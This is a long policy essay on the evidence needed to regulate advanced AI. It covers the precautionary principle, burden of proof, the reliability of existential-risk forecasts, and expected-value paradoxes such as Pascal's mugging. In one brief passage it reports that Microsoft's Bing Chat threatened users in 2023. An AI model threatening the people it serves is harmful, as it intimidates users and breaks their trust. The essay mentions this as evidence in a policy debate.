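The best-known objection to letting every fear justify regulation is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of the strong precautionary principle. The principle has been influential. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 suggested that an activity should not proceed where people do not fully understand its possible adverse effects. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, put the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle "leads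 in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to spray a marsh for mosquitoes. The principle forbids spraying, because the spray may poison the fish, but it also forbids leaving the mosquitoes alone, because they may carry a fever. It forbids spraying half the marsh too, since that carries some of both risks. Advanced AI raises the same problem. It might cause a catastrophe, but as Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, it might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have happened. A government that had to avoid every possible catastrophe would have to both stop the technology and speed it up.

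People still find the precautionary principle useful, and Sunstein thinks this is because they look at only some of the risks. They weigh losses more heavily than gains and trust nature more than technology. They fear whatever comes easily to mind, so air travel worries them more than heat waves. They react to how bad an outcome would be without considering how likely it is, and they overlook the side effects of rules. He says interested parties take advantage of this. European farmers, for example, invoke precaution against American competitors, who are far more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

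These are good reasons to look at all the risks, but not to demand proof. Sunstein himself writes that "a risk, even a low one, may well be enough" to justify regulation, and he gives the large sums that governments spend against terrorism as an example. His argument also counts against a policy of never regulating before the harm is certain. That policy gives clear directions only because it ignores the risks of not regulating, just as strong precaution ignores the risks of regulating.

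Defenders of precaution have replied with narrower versions. Some would ignore any harm for which the evidence falls below a fixed minimum. That would rule out the aliens, but the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the precaution's own harms meets the same minimum. Others would consider only the danger the precaution is meant to prevent. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection would then not have to consider the resistant bacteria that such prescriptions breed. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm of the precaution itself.

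Stephen Gardiner's version relies on the *maximin* rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is absurd as a general policy because people would have to refuse a chance at a large gain to avoid even a trivial harm. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases where nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avert the catastrophe, it requires little sacrifice, and every alternative might end in catastrophe.

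In such a case the precaution is plainly right, but Steel objects that the case is too easy to give much guidance about harder ones, because many decision rules that usually conflict with maximin would agree with it here. SB 1047 would have failed the test, because no audit can guarantee that a catastrophe won't happen, and the bill's critics denied that it was cheap. Another reply to Gardiner, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), uses examples from navigation to argue that precautionary practices are too diverse to rank from weak to strong.

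Steel thinks the solution is *proportionality*, which means matching the precaution to the risk, but he finds the usual statements of it too vague to settle what to do when the precaution is itself dangerous. Proportionality needs to include consistency, which means that a government must accept the same grounds against a rule as it accepts for it. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to ban advanced AI, then the mere possibility that AI would have stopped a pandemic is enough to forbid the ban, so a government can't use that version of the precautionary principle. But if the government counts only harms with a known mechanism and some supporting test results, it might find such a harm in releasing a certain model and none in testing the model for another month first. The principle would then favour the extra month of testing.

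Because people can imagine an unlimited number of harms, regulators are justified in asking for enough evidence to favour a frightening story over the opposite one that somebody else could invent. A laboratory test can provide that evidence long before the danger is proven.

### Rules that stay and benefits that never arrive

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for what he calls *permissionless innovation*. As Winter and Bullock summarize it, the government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through tools such as voluntary standards, but would otherwise let developers build what they liked.

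Winter and Bullock reject demanding strong evidence before regulating as a complete policy for AI, but they share many of the worries behind it. They write that governments are terrible at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. The hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. They also find that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, so an early mistake can be difficult to undo.

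An early rule can also lock in categories that soon stop fitting the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all of hiring "high-risk". It would cover both software that decides who gets a job and software that only turns a scanned application into text. If a law distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others, a company that invents a good form of partial supervision may face the same duties as one with no supervision, which gives companies less reason to develop such methods.

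Requiring strong evidence might also correct a bias, because the benefits that a rule prevents are easy to overlook. An official who regularly ignores the products a rule would keep off the market will regulate on too little evidence, and would do better with a standard that seems far too strict. Sunstein's point that people mind losses more than they miss gains is a reason to expect officials to make this mistake.

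A disaster that has never happened is as easy to overlook as a drug that nobody developed. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Demanding stronger evidence before regulating helps correct for the tendency to overlook undeveloped drugs, but it also makes a potential disaster easier to miss.

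Products become entrenched, just as rules do. A hospital that has dismissed its booking clerks can't easily give up the software that replaced them, and a company with billions in sales can afford lobbyists it couldn't when it was small. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, the venture capitalist Martin Casado (2024) complains that some policymakers feel they missed their chance to regulate social media and are trying to make up for it, but if they did miss it, that is a reason to act earlier.

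Thierer's supporters can reply that a product usually lasts because its users like it, while a bad rule can survive because a few people who profit from it support it. They can add that a government can still regulate an industry once it matures, but can't bring back the products that an early ban prevented. This argument is fair for bans but weaker for other rules, some of which help a technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the use of small drones grew rapidly after American regulators set clear rules for them in 2016, and that a 2000 law recognising electronic signatures promoted online commerce.

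The record on whether restrictions last is mixed. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a government backdoor into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. These restrictions could have done great damage, but as Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the courts and the executive eventually rolled them back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to more government surveillance, which society accepted.

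A legislature that worries about rules becoming outdated can pass a rule that expires after three years unless a new vote renews it, which is a simpler remedy than demanding strong evidence before regulating. The worry is a stronger argument against creating a licensing agency with its own staff, powers and clients, because letting such an agency expire is much harder.

Winter and Bullock make a more basic objection. Few people favour permissionless innovation in nuclear weapons, and a transformative AI system might matter as much to a military. They think people who would leave AI to the market usually assume, at least tacitly, that it won't become that powerful. If so, permissionless innovation depends on a forecast too, and its supporters should have to defend that forecast.

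### Keeping advocates and officials honest

The expected-value rule gives an official a lot of discretion. When the threshold for regulating is a 1.7% chance of danger, she can estimate the chance at 2% if she wants to regulate and at 1% if she doesn't, and nobody can show that either estimate is wrong. She would have somewhat less discretion if someone else set the standard of evidence in advance.

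The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency to describe rules that officials adopt before they understand the problem. It would require AI rules to follow a procedure drawn from a 1993 executive order and the White House's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis. Officials would first demonstrate that a problem exists, then define the outcome they want, list the alternatives and rank them. A regulator who claimed that AI-generated misinformation had affected an election would have to prove a substantial and typically systemic problem, not just cite a few isolated examples. The institute admits that regulators follow these principles inconsistently.

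There is also an economic argument that a strict standard can be useful even to a government that cares only about consequences. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a court's standard of proof should depend on how it changes behaviour outside the courtroom. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that might look bad in court. The standard that best balances these effects need not match any particular probability of guilt.

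The economist Aleksey Tetenov applied similar reasoning to statistical tests in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016). In his model, a company knows more than the regulator about whether its product is good, and must pay for a trial to get it approved. The regulator can set a test strict enough that a trial isn't worth paying for if the product is bad.

The same idea can apply to people who want a rule. Suppose established firms would gain $20 million from a rule against a new rival's product, and a study of the product costs $2 million. If the regulator accepts weak studies, a harmless product might fail 30% of the time. The firms can then expect to gain 0.30 × $20 million, or $6 million, from a study, so they will pay for one even if they know the product is harmless.

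Now suppose the regulator accepts only a strict test, which a harmless product fails 5% of the time. Studying a harmless product would cost the firms $2 million and bring in $1 million on average, so they wouldn't do it. Repeating the study wouldn't help, since each attempt loses $1 million on average. If they know that the product is dangerous, and the test detects this 60% of the time, they expect $12 million and go ahead. The firms break even when a harmless product fails 10% of the time ($2 million divided by $20 million), so with any stricter test they bring only the cases they believe in.

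A fixed standard of evidence works only if the regulator commits to it beforehand. If she decides case by case and accepts weaker evidence when the stakes are higher, firms can exaggerate the stakes. Protection against such exaggeration is an advantage of a fixed standard over expected value, and it doesn't depend on thinking that false alarms are worse than missed harms.

But the example assumes that whoever must produce the proof also stands to gain from it. A residents' association might want a rule that is worth $100 million to the public but only $1 million to its own members. Even if the danger is real, the members can expect to gain only $600,000 from a study that costs $2 million, so they won't commission it. A strict standard would then block true claims as well as false ones. In Tetenov's model, the burden of proof falls on the company that wants to sell the product, because it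 has the money, the knowledge and the most to gain. In advanced AI, the developers are in that position, so the theory supports making them prove safety at least as strongly as it supports making the government prove danger.

Developers also control much of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and according to Casper and colleagues, the company never published a report on what went wrong. They also quote a legal guide that warns companies about documents an opposing lawyer could use in court, such as an engineer's email to his supervisor about a possible flaw. If a government can't act without proof and developers hold the proof, a developer gains by not investigating risks too closely. Publicly funded research and compulsory disclosure would help, and many supporters of a high standard of evidence want both, but governments would have to require disclosure before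 they have the proof it is supposed to supply.

An evidence standard also can't constrain officials if it is as vague as the ones in the SB 1047 debate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute would require a "substantial" problem before regulating, and Casado a "reasonable understanding" of the risk. An official could stretch either phrase as easily as a probability estimate.

### Could regulation make the danger worse?

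Some opponents of early rules argue that regulation would increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about *nonproliferation*, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. If thousands of products rely on one company's model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access that safety research needs. A society that counted on keeping AI scarce would also be unprepared when somebody leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one. Winter and Bullock add that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so restricting it in democracies might not reduce the long-term chance of catastrophe.

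Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people to report software flaws, and help hospitals and schools test their own defences. Better defences would also leave less harm for a rule to avert. If they reduced the share of the loss that the rule would avert in the earlier example from 30% to 5%, the threshold would rise from 1.7% to 10%. However, this argument applies only to defences that governments will build, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the record on building them "underwhelming".

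Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, writes that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Fortune (2024) reported that he told a conference he clearly had a bias as a venture capitalist, and that he should be a voice in the debate without driving it. The firm's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* argues that existing laws should apply when people use AI to break them, and that any new law should clearly define the marginal risk.

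Part of this demand is right, since an expected-value calculation should also leave out harm that would happen without AI. But Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly than most people do, as a new class of risk, such as the first internet worms, that requires a fundamental change in policy. On that definition, a tool that made ordinary fraud ten times as common might add no marginal risk, because fraud is an old problem.

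Casado's demand is also hard to meet in time. Researchers can measure the risk an existing model adds, but Casper and colleagues note that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. Casado responds by pointing to past false alarms. Many people called GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, too dangerous to release. Yet by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with, he says, minimal effects on the threats people face. He also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing that year's presidential election. Supporters of early action should take such cases seriously. But he also says that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", and the record of older models is weak evidence about harms that require abilities those models lacked.

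The claim that regulation increases danger does not meet the standard Casado sets for AI risks. He says that some policies "might even weaken security", and mentions attempts to regulate mathematics and to put backdoors into phones and encryption. A backdoor does weaken security, because a thief can use it too, and that is a good argument against requiring one in an AI system. A duty to test a model or guard it against theft doesn't give thieves a way in. Casado offers no data on the effects of AI rules.

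Narayanan and Kapoor describe more plausible mechanisms, but the Windows worms are still an analogy, and a market with few suppliers might also fix flaws faster. In their 2024 essay they wrote that restricting AI development was "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). This is a forecast about a risk that they say nobody can forecast reliably. A reader commenting below the essay asked whether the uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the effects of policy choices, including inaction, are uncertain in both direction and size.

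Critics who warn that a restriction would backfire could reply that they don't have to prove it, because the restriction's sponsors bear the burden of proof and haven't shown that it would help. That is a reasonable defence of the more modest claim that nobody has shown the restriction would reduce the risk. But the claim that it would increase the risk is a prediction that needs evidence of its own. A legislator who dismisses the danger from AI as speculation has to apply the same standard of evidence to the danger from regulating it.

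The prediction also deserves more weight for some rules than for others. It is most plausible for licences and bans that leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, and much less plausible for duties to report accidents or protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both of those duties however AI develops.

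## Can an expected-value calculation be trusted when the probabilities are guesses?

An insurer can estimate the chance of a bicycle theft by counting past thefts. A government deciding whether to regulate advanced AI has no catastrophes to count, so it has to ask people for estimates, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If regulation is justified only when the chance of catastrophe is at least 2%, the government should regulate if the true chance is 3% but not if it is 0.3%.

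### The case against forecasting extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people because of controversial beliefs. Their objection would be much weaker if someone could show that a particular estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can, because no way of convincing a sceptic works for this risk.

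Most risk estimates come from counting events in a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer counts accidents among drivers in the same city, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. People have proposed reference classes for AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

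A good theory can replace a reference class. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. The theory works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

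That leaves personal judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. In the earlier example, where the threshold was 1.7%, a government would pass the rule if it used the AI experts' median and reject it if it used the superforecasters'.

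The government might try to settle this by checking forecasters' track records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record reveals almost nothing about skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both always know the true probability. F reports it, but G never gives a number below 1%, so G exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The two answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many questions would it take before F had a 95% chance of getting the better score?

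F and G differ only when the true probability is below 1%, which is the case for one question in a hundred, and even then they differ only slightly. F's average advantage is on the order of 0.01², or one ten-thousandth of a point, on the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. On the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, it is on the order of 0.01³, or one millionth. Luck moves individual scores far more than that (their variance is about 0.1), and the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Detecting F's advantage therefore takes on the order of 1/0.01⁴ questions, or a hundred million, with the logarithmic score, and about 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion, with the Brier score.

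These figures overstate the problem, because F and G answer different questions, few of which are about rare events. Suppose both answer the same thousand questions, with true probabilities spread between 0 and 1%. G expects ten of the events to happen, and only about five do. About a thousand such questions would be enough to tell F and G apart with 95% reliability on either score. But nobody can supply a thousand events that resemble extinction from AI. The main obstacle is this lack of a reference class, which also causes most of the scoring problem.

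Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to something that then happened, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean towards the high end of her range.

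In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, writing in a new preface that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to these particular estimates, not to expected-value calculations in general. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they see nothing wrong with using such calculations for biological risks. They cite a 2019 report warning that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimating that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries.

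### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, and the organisers scored the first 38 of 172 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in another technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

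Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts of AI risk makes them more accurate. This result partly answers them, but only for ordinary questions.

The most important result for regulation is that accuracy on the short-range questions had no significant correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. A government therefore can't use these accuracy scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%. The errors about AI are some evidence against the suspicion that forecasters exaggerate, because people who underestimate how fast a technology will improve may also underestimate how soon it could become dangerous. But they might still overestimate how dangerous it would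 then be.

More recent forecasts have also struggled to keep up with AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked for the length of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

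In its next survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%. These figures can't be compared directly with those of 2022, which were about extinction, but they show how much the estimates depend on how fast AI will improve, which the forecasters have repeatedly got wrong.

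Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance that this would happen by 2031. Together, these imply a roughly 15% chance by 2031 of a much milder event from any kind of AI risk. The MIT study's inclusion of democracy and privacy hardly seems enough to explain the difference between the two panels.

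The economist Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes a newer approach that might make such forecasts easier to check. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook asks AI forecasting systems how likely AI is to cause disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can score the forecasts of smaller disasters fairly soon, by checking whether those disasters happened. Good scores would be some evidence that the forecasts of larger disasters are reliable too, provided that large and small disasters have similar causes. The evidence would be much weaker if small AI disasters come from fraud and software errors and the largest would come from losing control of a system.

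### The chance of doom is not the number a government needs

In the expected-value formula, p is the probability of danger if the government does not pass the rule, but a headline estimate of the chance of doom usually factors in what the forecaster expects governments to do. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimists may be predicting that governments will ban or curb the technology. A legislature that rejected a rule because of these optimists' low estimates would be rejecting the kind of regulation those estimates assumed.

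It is also hard to say what doing nothing would mean. An astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. A world with advanced AI and no safety work is more difficult to define because, as a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed, companies work on making AI controllable anyway, since customers want products they can control. But a government only needs to compare a world with the present laws to one that also has the proposed rule.

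Such questions call for conditional forecasts, which seem harder than ordinary ones. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. Alexander adds that even a good conditional forecast can fall short, because a government wants to know whether its policy would cause the change.

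The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the probabilities. Examining pathways helps a legislature see where it could intervene with a rule. The legislature still needs probabilities, though, because no government could afford to guard against every possible pathway.

An expected-value calculation also needs forecasts of benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible effects its expert panel considered. That forecast has to meet the same standard of evidence as the panel's forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

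### Does ignorance favour a low number?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks it is a mistake to argue about the probability of doom. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) writes that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea where they would lead, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He adds that destruction is much easier to describe than the complicated ways a society adapts, so people become more pessimistic the longer they think about the future. He also argues that radical change is unavoidable, with or without AI.

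In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander imagines a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People could list a hundred things the aliens might want, from trading in uranium to winning converts, but that wouldn't make the chance of an attack 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and anyone could lower the number by inventing more of them.

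Past cases don't settle the matter either. A hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but according to Alexander, each time a more intelligent human species appeared, it wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Without an argument for choosing one comparison over the other, we have little reason to trust either number.

Cowen is right that vivid disasters are easy to invent, and his point about stability is a fair reminder that every option carries risks. But he also forecasts that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad", even though he says no one can foresee the technology's effects.

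Alexander's own rule doesn't work much better. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone equally ignorant about whether AI will end humanity, bring a golden age or change very little would have to give 50% to each, for a total of 150%. Ignorance doesn't support a high number or a low one. Alexander says his estimate of a 33% chance of extinction comes from having thought about the question, so a reader who finds his arguments weak has no reason to adopt it.

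Ignorance makes very low estimates of risk hard to defend, because a government can be confident in them only if it trusts the analysis behind them almost completely. Suppose a careful analysis puts the risk from a system at one in a million, but one such analysis in a hundred contains a serious mistake, and the risk in those cases is 1%. Then the overall risk is at least 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times what the analysis found.

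Professional forecasters have also defended the use of forecasts in policy. They point out that everyone with a view about regulation is already forecasting. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has made a prediction, but nobody can tell exactly what it was or check it later. With numbers, readers can also see when opinions change. In December 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its users' combined forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same weeks, newspapers carried confident articles both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't.

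This is good evidence that people can usefully forecast an event with few precedents. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) also set out to show that better methods improve the accuracy of forecasts about unique geopolitical events. They note the view that every event is unique in some way, so everything depends on the choice of reference class. Still, people forecasting the invasion could follow troop movements week by week and learned the outcome within three months. Someone forecasting extinction by 2100 has much less evidence to use, and nobody could score the forecast if extinction happened.

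### Confidence is different from probability

Two probability estimates can be equal and still deserve very different treatment. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish the probability an analyst gives from her confidence in it in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018). They say confidence depends on how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information would change the estimate.

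Someone might assign a 50% probability both to a fair coin landing heads and to one of two strangers winning a chess match. Watching the coin won't change the first estimate, but watching ten minutes of the match might move the second to 90%. This difference doesn't matter for a bet that has to be placed now and can't be changed, but it matters a great deal if the bettor can wait ten minutes.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do badly on the quality of the evidence and on the range of opinion. The findings on responsiveness are also discouraging, because new evidence may do little to narrow the disagreement. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, a group of worried experts, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, worked with a group of sceptics who put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds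 the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. Low confidence in an estimate is a reason to gather evidence, but some disagreements seem likely to remain despite most of the evidence that a few years can provide.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A bad estimate does the most damage when the stakes are extreme, because then even a tiny probability can decide the answer. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal with a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that this is true. His expected gain is therefore 100 days of happy life, which is worth more than the wallet, so he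 hands it over. If Pascal had assigned a lower probability, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more days.

Philosophers call the view that implies Pascal should pay *fanaticism*. On this view, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, however small, there is some prize so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the guaranteed benefit. Most people find this absurd, but rejecting it also has unwelcome consequences.

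In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show where maximizing expected value can lead. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability. Each trade seems good because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds. But after 50,000 such trades, she has less than one chance in a billion trillion of living through the night.

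She can avoid this result in only two ways. She can refuse one of the trades, but then there is some point at which she won't accept a tiny extra risk for any gain, however large, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or she can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the final one is worse than the first. She then has to give up the principle that when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

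Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that fanaticism is the least bad of these options. One way to be timid is to cap how much the total good in the world can count. But then the value of saving a life depends on how close the world is to the cap, so a government might need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt before it could decide how to respond to a flood.

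A simpler approach is to ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as one in a million, but many risks below the cutoff can add up to one well above it. If a thousand companies each impose a separate risk of one in two million on a city, a government that applies the cutoff to each company will ignore them all, even though the city faces a total risk of about one in 2,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning of some people who worry that AI could cause extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is fair when someone multiplies a tiny probability by all the people who might ever live, but not when the estimated probability is 1% or more. It would be reasonable, for example, to refuse to board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

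However, the probability that a single rule will prevent a catastrophe is much smaller than the probability of the catastrophe itself. Suppose one country's testing law lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion or so people alive today, the law saves 8,000 lives on average, which is an ordinary reason to pass a law. If we count ten million billion future people, it saves ten billion on average, and almost no cost could outweigh that. A government can avoid the mugger by basing its case on people now alive and their children, though someone who thinks all future people count equally will say that this leaves out most of what is at stake.

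### When the sum has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found a version of the same problem in climate policy, without assuming magical powers or infinite rewards. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he showed that the expected loss from climate change can be unlimited if the probability of extreme outcomes falls too slowly as the outcomes get worse. Economists call this result the *dismal theorem*.

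Suppose each step up in severity is half as likely as the one before but three times as harmful. The first step has a probability of 1/2 and a harm of 3, so it adds 1.5 to the expected loss. The second adds 1/4 × 9, or 2.25, and the third adds about 3.4. Each step adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit. If the first step were the same but harm rose by only 50% at each later step, the total would never exceed 6.

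Weitzman argued that climate change may resemble the first series. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and that ignorance makes extreme warming more probable than it would be under a normal bell curve. To value the harm, he used a standard economic assumption that losses hurt more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero.

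William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions, in which the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall slowly enough and the harm grows without limit. The second condition implies that society would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, and no society behaves like that. If the harm is limited, the expected loss is finite and economists can compare costs and benefits as usual.

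Nordhaus seems right about the infinity, but setting a limit doesn't make the answer reliable. If nothing beyond the tenth step of the first series can happen, the expected loss is about 170. If the series stops at the twentieth step, the expected loss is nearly 10,000, even though the chance of getting past the tenth step is only about one in a thousand. The answer depends almost entirely on where someone chose to stop. Charles Jones avoided the infinity by giving each life a fixed value, but his result also depended on where he stopped counting, and it grew when he included a future generation. Whoever presents such a calculation to a government should state the limit and show how changing it affects the answer.

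### Shrinking an estimate towards what is normal

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met this problem when people sent him calculations showing that some unusual charity did thousands of times as much good as the others. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), he argued that people should combine a rough estimate with what they already believe, rather than replace their beliefs with it, and that the rougher the estimate, the less weight they should give it.

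Suppose that past experience suggests most projects have a value near 0, with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds fall between −10 and 10. A new calculation puts the value of a project at 1,000, but its error also has a standard deviation of 1,000. If both follow the normal bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

best estimate = 1,000 × 10² / (10² + 1,000²) ≈ 0.1

The estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.1. If the mugger raises the claim to 10,000 and the error grows in proportion, the best estimate falls to 0.01, so promising more makes the offer worse. A modest estimate of 20 with an error of only 10 shrinks to 10, which is a hundred times the adjusted value of the 1,000 estimate. This is a good account of why a careful person ignores the mugger and still buys fire insurance. For a regulator, it means that a reliable estimate of a moderate harm can deserve more attention than a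 very uncertain estimate of a huge one.

The result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, a true value of 1,000 is a hundred standard deviations from the mean. That is practically impossible, so no rough calculation could justify believing that the project was exceptional. But real values often have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme cases are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For example, most inventions change very little, but a few, such as the steam engine, have enormous effects.

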